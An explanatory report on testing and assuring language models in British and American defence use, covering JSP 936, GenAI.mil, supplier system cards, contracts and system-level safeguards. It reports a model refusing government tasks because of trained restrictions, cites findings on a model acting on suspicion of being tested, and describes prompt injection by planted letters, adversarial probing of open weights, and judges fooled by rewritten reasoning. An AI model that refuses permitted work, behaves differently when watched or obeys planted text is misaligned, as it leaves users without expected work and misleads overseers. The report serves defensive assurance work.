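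The best British example of performance testing is a research project by Dstl and the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash. *Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge*, a Dstl case study from July 2025, describes their six months of work on Command: Modern Operations, a simulation that produces large volumes of data about each battle. They wanted to know whether an analyst could question a language model about the results. Their approach included retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages in the simulation's files and adds them to the model's prompt. They ran the model locally, which gave them more control over their data than an online service would.

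The team tested a set of use cases in two phases and built a tool to quantify the accuracy and reliability of the answers. This is close to what JSP 936 requires, because the task was narrow and the team set out to measure performance on it. The simulation can also supply part of a test oracle, because a tester can check an answer, such as which frigate fired first, against the log.

The case study concludes that language models can helpfully interrogate wargame results "if used in the right way", which is a much weaker claim than its title. It gives no accuracy figures, but the team built a tool to produce them, so unpublished results very probably exist. Even good results would not show how a fielded tool performs, because the project concerned research.

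### Swapping models on a common platform

On 2 December 2026, the British government named the first two winners of a £180 million scheme to become an early customer of British AI firms. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), the defence company Arondite received £3.1 million to extend Cobalt, a platform for coordinating missions that the Royal Navy, 16 Air Assault Brigade and the UK Commando Force already use. The extension will let the forces swap AI models from many suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. The announcement does not specify which kinds of model. Doubleword, the other winner, will give the government access to open-weight models on British infrastructure under an 18-month, £2 million contract.

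Swapping models makes the forces less dependent on any one supplier, but each new model needs its own evidence. A headquarters with five approved models and three sets of instructions would have 15 versions of the summariser to test. If each were tested on 300 nights, officers would have 4,500 summaries to mark. A common platform could reduce the rest of the testing work, because a team could replay the same nights through each model and compare the results. To do this, the forces would have to store the inputs and require a trial before each swap.

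Companies in the scheme test their technology in real-world settings, which could produce good evidence, but the announcement gives no criteria for those tests. According to the announcement, troops will get AI that "works even in the toughest frontline conditions". That can only be an aim at the point when the government awards a development contract.

### Who checks the output

MOD leaves staff to verify AI output themselves and does not centrally track the use of AI in policy documents, according to a freedom-of-information reply that Thomas reported in November 2026. Staff may well check their documents carefully, but without a central record the ministry has no ready way to find out how often they miss errors. It could estimate the error rate by comparing 200 randomly chosen AI-assisted documents with their sources, but it would first need a list of such documents.

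This reply seems to conflict with the Senior Officers' report, in which MOD describes most organisations as having a strong understanding of their "AI landscapes". Both can be true if the organisations record their AI projects but not each time an official asks an assistant to draft a paragraph. JSP 936 already requires staff to label documents produced with AI's help. If staff did so consistently and someone collected the labelled documents, the ministry would have a list of these uses.

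New Zealand is more restrictive. Rules released by its Ministry of Defence require a deputy secretary's approval before staff put permitted information into a generative AI tool, and again before they use its output in the ministry's work. Staff must also check the facts, and they cannot use these tools on standard defence force devices. The second approval makes a senior person answerable for the result, but it does not show that the output is reliable, because a deputy secretary who sees only the finished paper is no better placed than its author to notice what the model left out.

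### NATO's certification standard

NATO planned to turn its principles for responsible AI into checks that a project could pass or fail. Its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began developing a certification standard in February 2023 and planned to finish it by the end of that year. According to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023), the standard was to include quality controls and help companies and institutions keep new AI and data projects in line with international law and NATO's values.

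In November 2023, a senior NATO official still expected the standard on time and said that NATO would revise its AI strategy and include language on generative AI, according to C4ISRNET's *NATO to update artificial intelligence strategy amid new threats* (2023). That commitment applied to the strategy, so it does not show that the standard would address language models.

When NATO set out the board's duties, it committed its own bodies to comply with the standard "once issued". NATO had therefore not yet issued the standard, and it is unclear whether it has since. Until the standard applies, the duties rely on project owners to periodically assess their own adherence to the principles. Member states may choose whether to use the board's toolkits. A self-assessment can record useful evidence, but the people completing it have a stake in the result.

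A published standard could still leave most of the problem unsolved. Suppose NATO certified the report summariser after checking its legal basis, data handling and documentation. The certificate would show little about what its summaries left out unless the standard also required a trial with a stated limit on omissions. The certificate would also need to name the model version and instructions it covered.

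### GenAI.mil's growth

The largest known case is GenAI.mil, a Pentagon website where staff can use commercial language models. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. On launch day, staff saw a pop-up with the words "I want YOU to use AI". Some army staff wondered whether it was a cyberattack (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*). Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told every member in a memo to log in and use the tools immediately. About a week later, DefenseScoop (2025) found a mixed reception and many questions.

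GenAI.mil still grew quickly. The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* covers the growth from December 2025 to June 2026. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) reported 1.1 million unique users in February. By the end of August the total had passed 1.7 million, in a workforce of about 3 million. These figures count everyone who has used the site, whether once or every day.

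Part of the growth in users came from military orders. The Navy made GenAI.mil its mandatory generative-AI platform for sensitive unclassified work and told its commands to move to it by 30 April 2026, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). A high user count is therefore weak evidence that the tools work well.

The number of users affects how much assurance the platform needs. If one user in ten made one request a day and 1% of the answers contained a material error, staff would receive about 1,700 such errors daily. Most might be harmless or easy to spot, but staff could miss many of the others.

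### Security testing of ChatGPT and Grok

OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on 9 February that the company was joining the platform, but staff could not use ChatGPT there until 31 August. Grok became available the same day, in a version the Pentagon lists as Starshield AI. In the meantime, some reports described both as already on the site, so an announcement is poor evidence that a force has fielded a model.

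Preparing ChatGPT for the US military took months of security work. Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) gives a former defence official's account of the process. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the Pentagon's networks, builds a separate environment for the model. The National Security Agency then looks for ways attackers might get in or the model might get out. Preparation also includes tracking users' security conditions and anticipating their requests.

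The Pentagon accredited both products at Impact Level 5, which DefenseScoop's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) describes as the highest authorisation for environments that hold sensitive unclassified data. OpenAI says that data on the platform stays within the government environment and does not train its public or commercial models. The accreditation and OpenAI's statement together are substantial evidence about security.

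These measures are only slight evidence about the quality of a model's answers. Looking for ways that a model might escape does test its behaviour, and anticipating users' requests could be a first step towards an operating envelope. But Impact Level 5 accreditation concerns the environment and the data in it, so two models in the same environment could have the same accreditation even if one invented ten times as many facts as the other.

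The model can also change soon after approval. DefenseScoop reported that ChatGPT users started with GPT-5.4 Terra and would soon get GPT-5.6 Terra. If the Pentagon had measured how often the first model omitted important facts, it would have needed to repeat the measurement for the second.

Anthropic's Claude is missing from the platform because Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms, not because of its test scores. Anthropic wanted limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted to use any model for all lawful purposes. The platform's selection of models is therefore not a ranking of their reliability.

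### What the Pentagon has shown about performance

The Pentagon says ChatGPT is for unclassified, document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Officials suggested tasks such as reconciling supply records and drafting transport requirements. Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they did not want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat. The department is developing separate tools for classified networks. The report summariser probably could not run on GenAI.mil, because a headquarters' overnight reports are usually classified.

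"Planning" is still a broad category that could include a travel schedule or an order for thousands of troops. In testimony to Congress in May 2026, the Pentagon said that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise. According to Military Times, nine writers finished in six weeks, compared with six to nine months for a much larger staff.

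This is the most specific performance claim the Pentagon has made for the platform. It suggests that elapsed time fell by at least three-quarters and working hours fell by more. But it is one example, with no matched group working without the tool, and it measures speed. An order produced quickly could still contain errors, such as sending two units down the same road. The corps could have tested quality by removing the dates and authors' names from this order and several older ones, then asking experienced planners to count the errors in each. It may have done so, but the testimony as reported covers only time and staff.

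According to TechRadar's *Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can*, officials have also promoted the platform for writing reports to Congress, and the department must send more than 1,400 of these a year. The work is administrative, but an error could mislead Congress in its oversight of the armed forces. The Pentagon's February press release announcing the addition of ChatGPT did not address the risk of factual errors, as an article carried by JTNC, a military networking office, pointed out.

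Having several models on one site could be a safeguard. Lopez notes in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that users can now get a first, second and third opinion. How much this helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Suppose each of three models misses an important warning on 4% of nights. All three would miss it on about 0.006% of nights if their errors were independent, but on 4% if they failed on the same nights. The Pentagon could measure the overlap in their errors by running all three on the same documents.

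### The Pentagon's independent test office

The US military's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) judges whether systems work in realistic conditions, and reports to both Congress and the head of the defense department. The office's mission includes identifying where in its operating envelope a weapon system performs well and where it does not.

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows why such evaluations matter. The office found four of 11 systems operationally effective, four partially effective and three ineffective. Across 26 evaluations, it judged the testing adequate in 16, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four. Testing fell short partly because some systems were fielded early without operational tests and some test versions differed from the fielded ones. Both problems could easily arise with a hosted language model. The success rates do not transfer to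 language models, because most of the systems assessed are weapons, vehicles or sensors.

No chapter title in the report names a language model. The report covers the year to 30 September 2025, and GenAI.mil opened ten weeks later, so the following year's report is the first that could include it. Whether it does will depend partly on the office's criteria for oversight, which are high cost, strong interest from Congress or the department, and importance to warfighting. GenAI.mil has attracted strong interest, but officials could reasonably treat it as office software.

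The office also has less capacity after large staff cuts in 2025. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the cuts left the remaining employees with too much work and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. An evaluation could therefore be missing because there were too few testers or because it was judged unnecessary.

Written guidance is less of a gap. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development, and DOT&E's 2024 *Executive Summary* lists a forthcoming manual on operational tests of AI. But *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the department's developmental test office, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging", so a programme could follow the guidance and still lack a settled way to test a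 language model.

### Disclosed evidence against the written rules

The disclosures from the four best-documented cases are uneven:

| Use | Security evidence | Performance evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI at Defence Equipment and Support | Secure by Design | A statement that use follows MOD policy |
| AI for the Strategic Defence Review | Separation from networks | A minister's statement that it helped staff |
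| Dstl's wargame research | A local model | A tool for measuring accuracy, without figures |
| GenAI.mil | Impact Level 5 and testing by two agencies | Time saved on one exercise order |

None of these disclosures contains what JSP 936 requires, starting with a defined operating context and demonstrated performance across it, though Dstl's project comes closest. JSP 936 does not bind the Pentagon, but its requirements are a useful guide there. GenAI.mil has clear limits on information, such as its ban on classified material and the Navy's ban on personal and health data. Its operators have published no comparable limits on performance, such as a maximum rate of invented facts in a logistics summary.

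Evidence can be missing without anyone having broken a rule. MOD excludes low-risk office tools from JSP 936, and few people would want a 300-document trial before using a model to fill in a travel form. But the same approved assistant can also handle an operations order, and a light check that may be proportionate for the form gives a commander little reason to trust the order.

### Interpreting silence

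Test results may be missing from the public record for several reasons. They may exist but remain unpublished, as is likely for Dstl's project. Officials may withhold information deliberately, as they did for the defence review, or nobody may have run a test. The ministry has confirmed that it has no central record for AI-assisted policy documents, so a ministry-wide error rate probably does not exist.

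The absence of published results is stronger evidence that no trial took place if organisations usually publish them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a performance trial took place. If no results appear, the probability that there was no trial rises from 50% to about 59% if organisations publish 30% of such trials, and to about 91% if they publish 90%. Armed forces have good reasons to keep results secret, since an enemy could exploit a known weakness. But the Pentagon has publicised GenAI.mil's user numbers and time savings, and a good accuracy figure for unclassified work would probably have been worth publicising too. The silence is therefore modest evidence against a large, successful accuracy trial, and much weaker evidence against small or disappointing ones.

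A risk owner inside a ministry can ask for the test report, the model version, the sample of documents and the pass mark, which is better than inferring anything from silence. If another ally ran the trial and will not share this evidence, the risk owner cannot include the trial in the assurance case, however good the results were.

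## What a military buyer can find out about a commercial model

A headquarters that wants to use a commercial language model can ask the company that built it questions. The company will have answered some of them in a system card, the document that developers publish with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. The headquarters can get more answers through a contract, or by sending the model requests and studying the replies.

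### MOD's expectations of suppliers

In paragraph 198 of JSP 936, MOD requires as much confidence in AI that it buys as in AI that it develops itself. It acknowledges that this confidence can be harder to establish than with traditional software, and that teams may need extra assurance capabilities of their own where evidence falls short. The standard therefore stays the same when a supplier discloses little, and either MOD produces the missing evidence or a risk owner accepts the gap.

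The table compares the main expectations with what the buyer of a leading hosted model can typically get:

| What MOD expects | Supplier's system card | Contract | Interface to the hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions, dependencies, known weaknesses and operating envelope (165 and 166) | Weaknesses found in the supplier's own tests, rarely on military tasks | Could oblige the supplier to report new weaknesses | Errors that the team finds by testing |
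| Supplier competence (200) | An account of how the company tests its models | Could require evidence about staff and processes | Nothing direct |
| Origin of all training and test data (202) | Broad categories, such as public web pages | Could require records or an audit | At best, signs that the model has memorised a text |
| Access to data, algorithms and models through life (203) | Nothing | Could place copies with a third party | Use of the model while the service lasts |
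| Freedom to modify and operate the AI despite foreign export controls (204) | Nothing | Could disclose restrictions, but can't override foreign law | Only the settings that the supplier offers |
| Compliance of non-UK AI with MOD's ethical policy (113) | The supplier's own principles | Could require information for MOD's ethics statement | Examples of the model's behaviour |

The gap is widest for training data. Paragraph 202 is compulsory, unlike paragraphs 203 and 204, which are only recommendations. It covers all the data used in training and testing, partly to ensure that nobody has planted vulnerabilities in the data. Commercial developers train on text from a vast number of websites, and many keep the exact mixture secret. A team buying such a model almost certainly cannot comply and will have to rely on the tailoring clause.

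Paragraph 166 leaves more to judgement, requiring the risk owner to have "appropriate access to relevant information" about an existing model before a team reuses it. For the summariser, the most relevant fact is how often it omits a warning, which a general system card is unlikely to include. The team can measure that rate through its own testing, though testing won't reconstruct the training data.

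Many ministries will buy from a contractor that builds on someone else's model. Under paragraph 201, MOD must require the contractor to argue convincingly that the third-party software has not undermined confidence in the result. A small British firm that builds the summariser on an American model may know little more about that model than the headquarters does, so its argument would have to rely on its own trials and the safeguards it has built around the model.

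### Two documents called a system card

The Defence AI Centre's handbook includes a template for a system card, the name suppliers also use for their own document. According to Whittaker, the ministry's system card is a "single source of truth" about the risks and environment of a whole system. For the summariser, it would describe the written instructions, the feed of reports and the officer who checks the page. A supplier's system card can't describe these because the supplier has never seen them.

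A team could complete the ministry's model card by copying in the supplier's benchmark scores, without any evidence of how well the model summarises military reports. CSIS reports that teams across UK defence now use the card but have no shared vocabulary for comparing products. It recommends that the Defence AI Centre publish what minimum evidence is needed at each of the five risk ratings. Until then, two teams could enter very different evidence and both regard their cards as complete.

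Powell and Oswald (2024), in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, found that suppliers' model and system cards often fail to separate claims from evidence. They also noted that OpenAI's card for GPT-4, a long document without a fixed structure, made it easy to be convinced by the evidence included and hard to see what was missing.

Suppliers have become more willing to publish unflattering results, such as Anthropic's figures on how often Mythos 5.2 linked its choices to a suspicion that it was being tested. These results help a buyer decide what to test, but a reader who doesn't know what to look for can still miss what a long model card leaves out.

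### The Alan Turing Institute's proposal

Powell and Oswald, at the UK's national institute for data science and AI, proposed a template that the supplier and the government customer would fill in together. They had interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia and held a workshop with 11 industry representatives. Their template has six parts:

| Part | What it would record for the summariser |
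|---|---|
| Summary | Purpose, version, suppliers and main concerns |
| Mission and legal compliance | Permitted uses, legal basis and why the headquarters prefers the tool to an officer |
| Supply chain | Who carried out each stage of development, and where the data, hardware, computing power and models came from |
| Performance and security | Trial results, the reasons for choosing each measure, and red-team reports |
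| Ethics | Evidence on fairness, transparency, empowerment and privacy |
| Future reviews | Staff training, monitoring, and dates for updates and reassessment |

The template is useful mainly because of the conditions Powell and Oswald attached to it. They wanted a separate guide to acceptable evidence, reviewers with technical, legal and ethical skills, and contract clauses requiring suppliers to be open. The people who fill in a card would not assess it. Where possible, a security-cleared employee of the supplier would contribute, so the two sides could discuss sensitive uses freely.

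If the supplier won't cooperate, the customer fills in what information it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. One interviewee called data provenance the "biggest issue" with third-party AI. But the study left open whether a supplier's refusal to reveal the source of its training data should count as a red flag in defence, which is the question a buyer of a commercial language model most needs answered. The study also did not examine language models in depth.

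In a shorter brief, Powell and Oswald (2024) explained that the proposal builds on Bailo, a process developed at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, for managing machine-learning models. The government later listed the proposal as a case study in its public collection of assurance techniques. The entry, the Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, acknowledges that the method needs considerable staff capacity and that suppliers may be reluctant to share all the relevant information. The listing does not mean that the government has adopted the method, and no British agency appears to have announced that it uses the template. MOD's handbook now includes its own system cards, though the ministry may have taken the idea from elsewhere.

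### What a contract could secure

One of Powell and Oswald's interviewees said that "contract is king". They suggested clauses giving the customer or an independent auditor the right to make spot checks and see how the supplier obtained its data. The supplier could show its intellectual property to auditors in a protected setting without handing it over to the customer.

CSIS found that MOD's standard conditions are poorly suited to this. The ministry wrote them around patents, designs and technical documents, and they do not reach training data, model weights, evaluation data or configuration files. The think tank recommends new standard clauses for each of these, with further terms for contracts above a set threshold:

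- A neutral third party would hold the training data, weights and configuration files in escrow, so that MOD could recover them if the supplier failed or refused access.
- MOD would have exit arrangements, the right to step in and run the service, and a successor named in advance.
- The supplier would give a minimum period of notice before withdrawing or materially changing the service.
- The supplier would provide the tools and documents needed to move to another provider.
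- At the award of the contract and after any material change, the supplier would disclose which underlying models and components it used and in which countries it ran them.

These terms would be easier to get from a contractor building a detector than from a leading language-model company, because the weights are the language-model company's most valuable asset and MOD is only one of its many customers. Escrow would also be of limited use unless MOD had the hardware, software and engineers to run the model.

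A notice period is a more realistic request, and the team can work out how long it needs. If three officers each mark all 300 summaries, at 20 minutes a summary, each officer will spend 100 hours marking. At two hours a day, a retest takes ten working weeks, so 30 days' notice of a new model would be far too short. The headquarters would need a longer notice period, more markers or a way to keep using the old version.

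CSIS also wants contracts to fund monitoring and retraining throughout a system's life and to specify what triggers a retraining decision. Buyers may have little time to negotiate these terms. In April 2026, the MOD opened a three-month route for buying software and AI, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of 6.5 years to award. Standard clauses would help because each team could reuse them.

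### What open weights reveal

A ministry that downloads an open-weight model gets some of these protections without negotiating. It can keep one version indefinitely, test it on classified reports without showing them to the supplier, scan the weights for hidden triggers and train the model further for military work. This largely meets the recommendation for lasting access to the model, but not to the data and algorithms behind it.

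A buyer can usually learn little from the download about where the model came from. Some developers publish their training data, but most release only the weights, so paragraph 202 remains a problem. A team could inspect every weight and still not know what text the model was trained on, or why it left a minefield out of a summary. Without a contract, the team also can't require evidence of the developer's competence. These gaps matter more if the developer is in a country that the UK distrusts.

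An enemy could download the same model and privately try thousands of wordings for a planted letter until one reliably made the model omit a warning. With a hosted model, the supplier might notice such attempts and block the account. The headquarters can make the enemy's task harder by keeping its instructions to the model and any further training secret.

The choice also depends on performance. Suppose an open model omits a warning on 3% of test nights and a hosted one on 1%. The 1% figure may no longer apply after an unannounced change to the hosted model. A risk owner could reasonably choose the open model for a remote headquarters that would struggle to monitor a hosted service, and the hosted one where officers check every page.

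### Testing by outsiders

A buyer who can't examine a supplier closely may be able to rely on someone who can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models before release, including Mythos 5.2, and published some of its findings. It looks mainly for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour. As a government body, it might also be able to tell MOD about findings too sensitive to publish, if its agreements with developers allow this.

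Evaluators now also work inside the companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff from METR, a non-profit evaluator, had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto a report. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

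OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

These arrangements could provide good evidence of a supplier's competence, which a buyer otherwise has to judge largely from the supplier's own account. If METR found that Anthropic's tests had missed a serious weakness, a risk owner would know to give less weight to the system card. But a redaction might hide a detail that a headquarters needs, and the supplier might replace the model before a delayed report appears. The evaluators also chose their questions to address the risks of advanced AI, so they are unlikely to count missing warnings in situation reports.

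MOD's testing service, the AI Model Arena, is closer to that task. The Ministry of Defence (2025) announced it in November 2025 and aimed to have it running by March 2026. CSIS describes it as a recently launched pilot that tests models in realistic missions, with varied inputs and adversarial conditions. It still lacks permanent funding and a defined way to use its results in monitoring after purchase. If the arena could replay a headquarters' own reports on a secure network, it would supply evidence that AISI and an embedded evaluator are unlikely to collect.

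### Anthropic's influence over Claude

A supplier can also affect how its model behaves after the sale. In March 2026, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The same dispute kept Claude off GenAI.mil. Two courts have since reached opposite results on two versions of the designation.

One version relies on a 2018 information technology law, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or spy on its use. A back door hidden in a router would be an example. Anthropic's restrictions are different because the company describes many of them openly.

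On 25 September 2026, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, nevertheless upheld this designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The majority found that the Pentagon had ample support for its decision. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and these had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude to be used in a military operation already under way. The majority concluded that the Pentagon couldn't be certain Claude would perform as needed.

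Besides the restrictions it knew about, the government feared undisclosed ones that could endanger troops and civilians, Lawfare reported. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might "pull the plug" at any time because of its views on AI safety.

Anthropic replied that it has no way to control its models after handing them over. Its lawyer argued that the government could decline to buy a model that didn't meet its needs, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported. In its later petition to the full court, the company said the ruling gives the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, a technology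 trade association, argued in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the meaning of supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position.

Both sides' technical claims can be true. Once a customer has a fixed copy on its own network, the supplier may be unable to change it, but the restrictions it trained into the model beforehand are still there. An assurance team would therefore have to treat each kind of influence separately:

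| Supplier's influence | Does a fixed copy on the customer's network remove it? | What the customer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour trained into the model | No | Test for refusals on realistic requests |
| Contractual limits on use | No | Agree on borderline cases before relying on the model |
| Changes to a hosted model or its filters | Yes | Otherwise, monitor the service and require notice |
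| Withdrawal of the service | Mostly, though a licence can still end | Rehearse working without the model |

Trained restrictions are the easiest of these to measure. "More than one occasion" isn't a refusal rate, because it leaves out how many requests Claude handled. A team could give the model 300 realistic requests and count the refusals, as it would for any supplier's model. The test could still miss rare or deliberately hidden restrictions, so the government's worry has some basis. But that worry applies to every closed model, and a company that states its limits in a contract gives the buyer more warning than one that doesn't disclose them. The government's best counterargument is that the written limits still led to a dispute during an operation.

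The other version of the designation relies on a different law, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). A federal court in California temporarily blocked that version in March and ruled against it in August. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation. The government says the ruling does not undermine the designation under the 2018 law because the two were separate actions, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

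On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear its case. Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The September ruling stands unless the court changes it.

Excluding a supplier could also affect allies that share systems with American forces. The 2018 law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from subcontracts as well as from direct purchases. A British firm that built the summariser on Claude might therefore have to replace the model before supplying the same tool to an American headquarters. The two allies would then run different models, and the British trial results would not cover the American version.

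## Assuring the whole system instead of the model

A buyer who can find out little about a commercial model still controls the rest of the system, including which reports the model receives, what it can do with its output, and who checks the morning page. Engineers have long built dependable equipment from parts that sometimes fail. An airliner, for example, can lose an engine and still land. If the same approach works for the summariser, the risk owner mainly needs evidence about the headquarters' whole process for producing the page.

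### The case that assurance transfers

In paragraph 207 of JSP 936, MOD tells teams to consider AI assurance in the context of the surrounding system. Some systems can tolerate wrong outputs if the overall outcome is acceptable, and MOD warns that refusing to allow for this could lose the benefits of AI. MOD adds in paragraph 60 that testing can show the overall level of risk even if nobody can explain an individual output. Teams must refer any new hazard they find the AI introduces to the system-level safety process (paragraph 142), which can deal with it outside the model. The headquarters therefore has to prove that the model's omission of a minefield very rarely misleads the commander, not that the model never omits one.

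Paragraph 208 adds a comparison with whatever the AI replaces. For example, if software now plans vehicle routes that people used to plan, the team may argue that the risk of failure is no greater than before. Paragraph 77 suggests a matching target, "Globally At Least Equivalent", but only where the existing standard of performance is acceptable. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) also lists comparison with a baseline as a recognised type of safety argument.

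The comparison helps because officers leave things out too, so the summariser doesn't need a failure rate near zero. Suppose a panel lists the threat warnings in 300 nights of reports. Officers writing by hand missed a warning on 12 nights, and officers using the tool missed one on nine. On three of those nights, both missed a warning. The miss rate was one percentage point lower with the tool, with a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the team could be 95% confident that the tool was at most 1.1 points worse than the officers. Ruling out any disadvantage at these rates would take about 1,350 nights. The risk owner therefore has to decide before the trial how much worse the tool can be, and the headquarters has to measure its own officers' errors, which it may never have done.

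### An assurance case for the summariser

The top claim could be that, when watchkeepers use the summariser as approved, the commander's briefing carries no more risk from missing or invented threats than it did when officers wrote the page by hand. Four claims would support it:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use the tool only for the morning briefing | A single button with fixed instructions, access records, monthly checks of the log | Other readers may reuse the page |
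| The page, after review, is at least as good as a handwritten one | The paired trial, with watchkeepers reviewing in realistic time | The nights that matter most may be unlike the trial nights |
| A wrong or manipulated page can do only limited harm | No power to send or change anything, red-team attacks, a rule that orders rest on original reports | Busy staff may not open the original reports |
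| The tested system is the one in service | A fixed copy of the model, version records for the instructions, expiry conditions | Watchkeepers' habits can change when the software doesn't |

The second claim makes the comparison. The first and fourth establish that the trial is relevant to use in service, and the third covers limiting the damage from errors that get through.

The weakest inference is from the trial nights to a night of heavy fighting. More reports would arrive, in worse English, and the model might omit more. The watchkeeper would also have less time to check the page, so that safeguard would weaken at the same time. A trial on ordinary nights can't show how the two effects combine.

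The headquarters could partly avoid relying on that inference. If no trial night had more than 80 reports, the software could be set to reject larger batches and direct the watchkeeper to the originals. Paragraph 75 requires constraints of this kind, partly because they make the risk easier to quantify. But the headquarters would then lose the tool on the busiest nights, when watchkeepers may be out of practice at writing the page themselves. MOD considers it essential that training include scenarios that force people back to the older way of working (paragraph 129), and watchkeepers could also write one page a week without the tool to stay in practice.

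### Restricted sources and permissions

The simplest safeguard is to give the model very little access. The summariser only needs to read one night's reports and write one page, so it doesn't need the internet, email, a memory or the headquarters' other files. If an attacker uses a planted letter to take control of the model's output, they can spoil the page but can't send a message or copy a document.

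A tester can verify these limits with ordinary software testing, by trying to make the software open a forbidden file. The result doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so this part of the assurance case is as strong for a language model as for a detector. It still holds if the supplier changes the model, provided the headquarters controls the software that enforces the permissions.

Access limits do nothing about errors in the permitted output, however. A summariser locked in this way can still omit the minefield.

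### Rules checked before an action runs

An agent needs some power to act, so the headquarters has to restrict particular actions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small programming language for writing such restrictions. Each rule specifies an event that triggers it, the conditions to check, and a response, such as stopping the action or asking the user. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, ordinary code checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, pauses the transfer and asks for confirmation.

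The hand-written rules worked well in tests. A robot agent had carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in a category, such as pouring water on a laptop. With the rules, it carried out none in any of the ten categories. The share of safe tasks it completed fell slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving agent using the rules obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios, which were chosen because cars had broken the law in them. Checking the rules' conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while the code and robot agents took 10 to 25 seconds to run.

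The results for agents that write code were less clear-cut. These agents tried to run code in response to risky instructions 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of the programs, or 79%. The figure rises to 91% if two categories in which the agents had not written the requested flaw are excluded. For one kind of security weakness, the rules flagged only three of 25 programs. Wang and colleagues inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

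They wrote these rules from the test set's descriptions of the risks, so the results show how well rules stop dangers that somebody has already described. Rules written by OpenAI's o1, which newer models have long since surpassed, did worse. They caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of the eight driving violations. For the robot, they missed about three hazards in ten, and one rule banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

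If the headquarters let its summariser distribute the page, a rule could check each recipient's clearance and require an officer's approval, but no such rule could check whether the page was complete. Richard and colleagues likewise argue that a mission goal in ordinary language is too vague for anyone to prove that an agent meets it, so they recommend formal rules for the boundaries of its behaviour. They also describe contracts under which an agent must obey a rule with at least a stated probability. A team would have to run trials to establish that probability, with the same sample sizes as before.

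### Independent checks on the page

A second check is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the model. For the summariser, a simple keyword search could scan the reports for words such as "minefield" and "ambush" and list every mention that the summary leaves out. It would miss an unusually worded warning, but a planted instruction could not make it ignore a listed word.

Suppose the model omits a warning on 4% of nights, the search program catches half of these omissions, and the watchkeeper catches a third. If the two checks fail independently, an omission survives on about 1.3% of nights. If the watchkeeper notices only omissions that the program also finds, one survives on 2% of nights. A phrase like "locals report unfamiliar vehicles" could easily get past all three, so the team should measure the checks together.

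A second language model could catch some warnings that a word search misses, though such judges are weak at finding omissions. Richard and colleagues describe another problem with using them to check agents. In one study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. A judge at the headquarters should therefore see the reports and the finished page, but not the summariser's account of how it wrote the page. Richard and colleagues consider model judges better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

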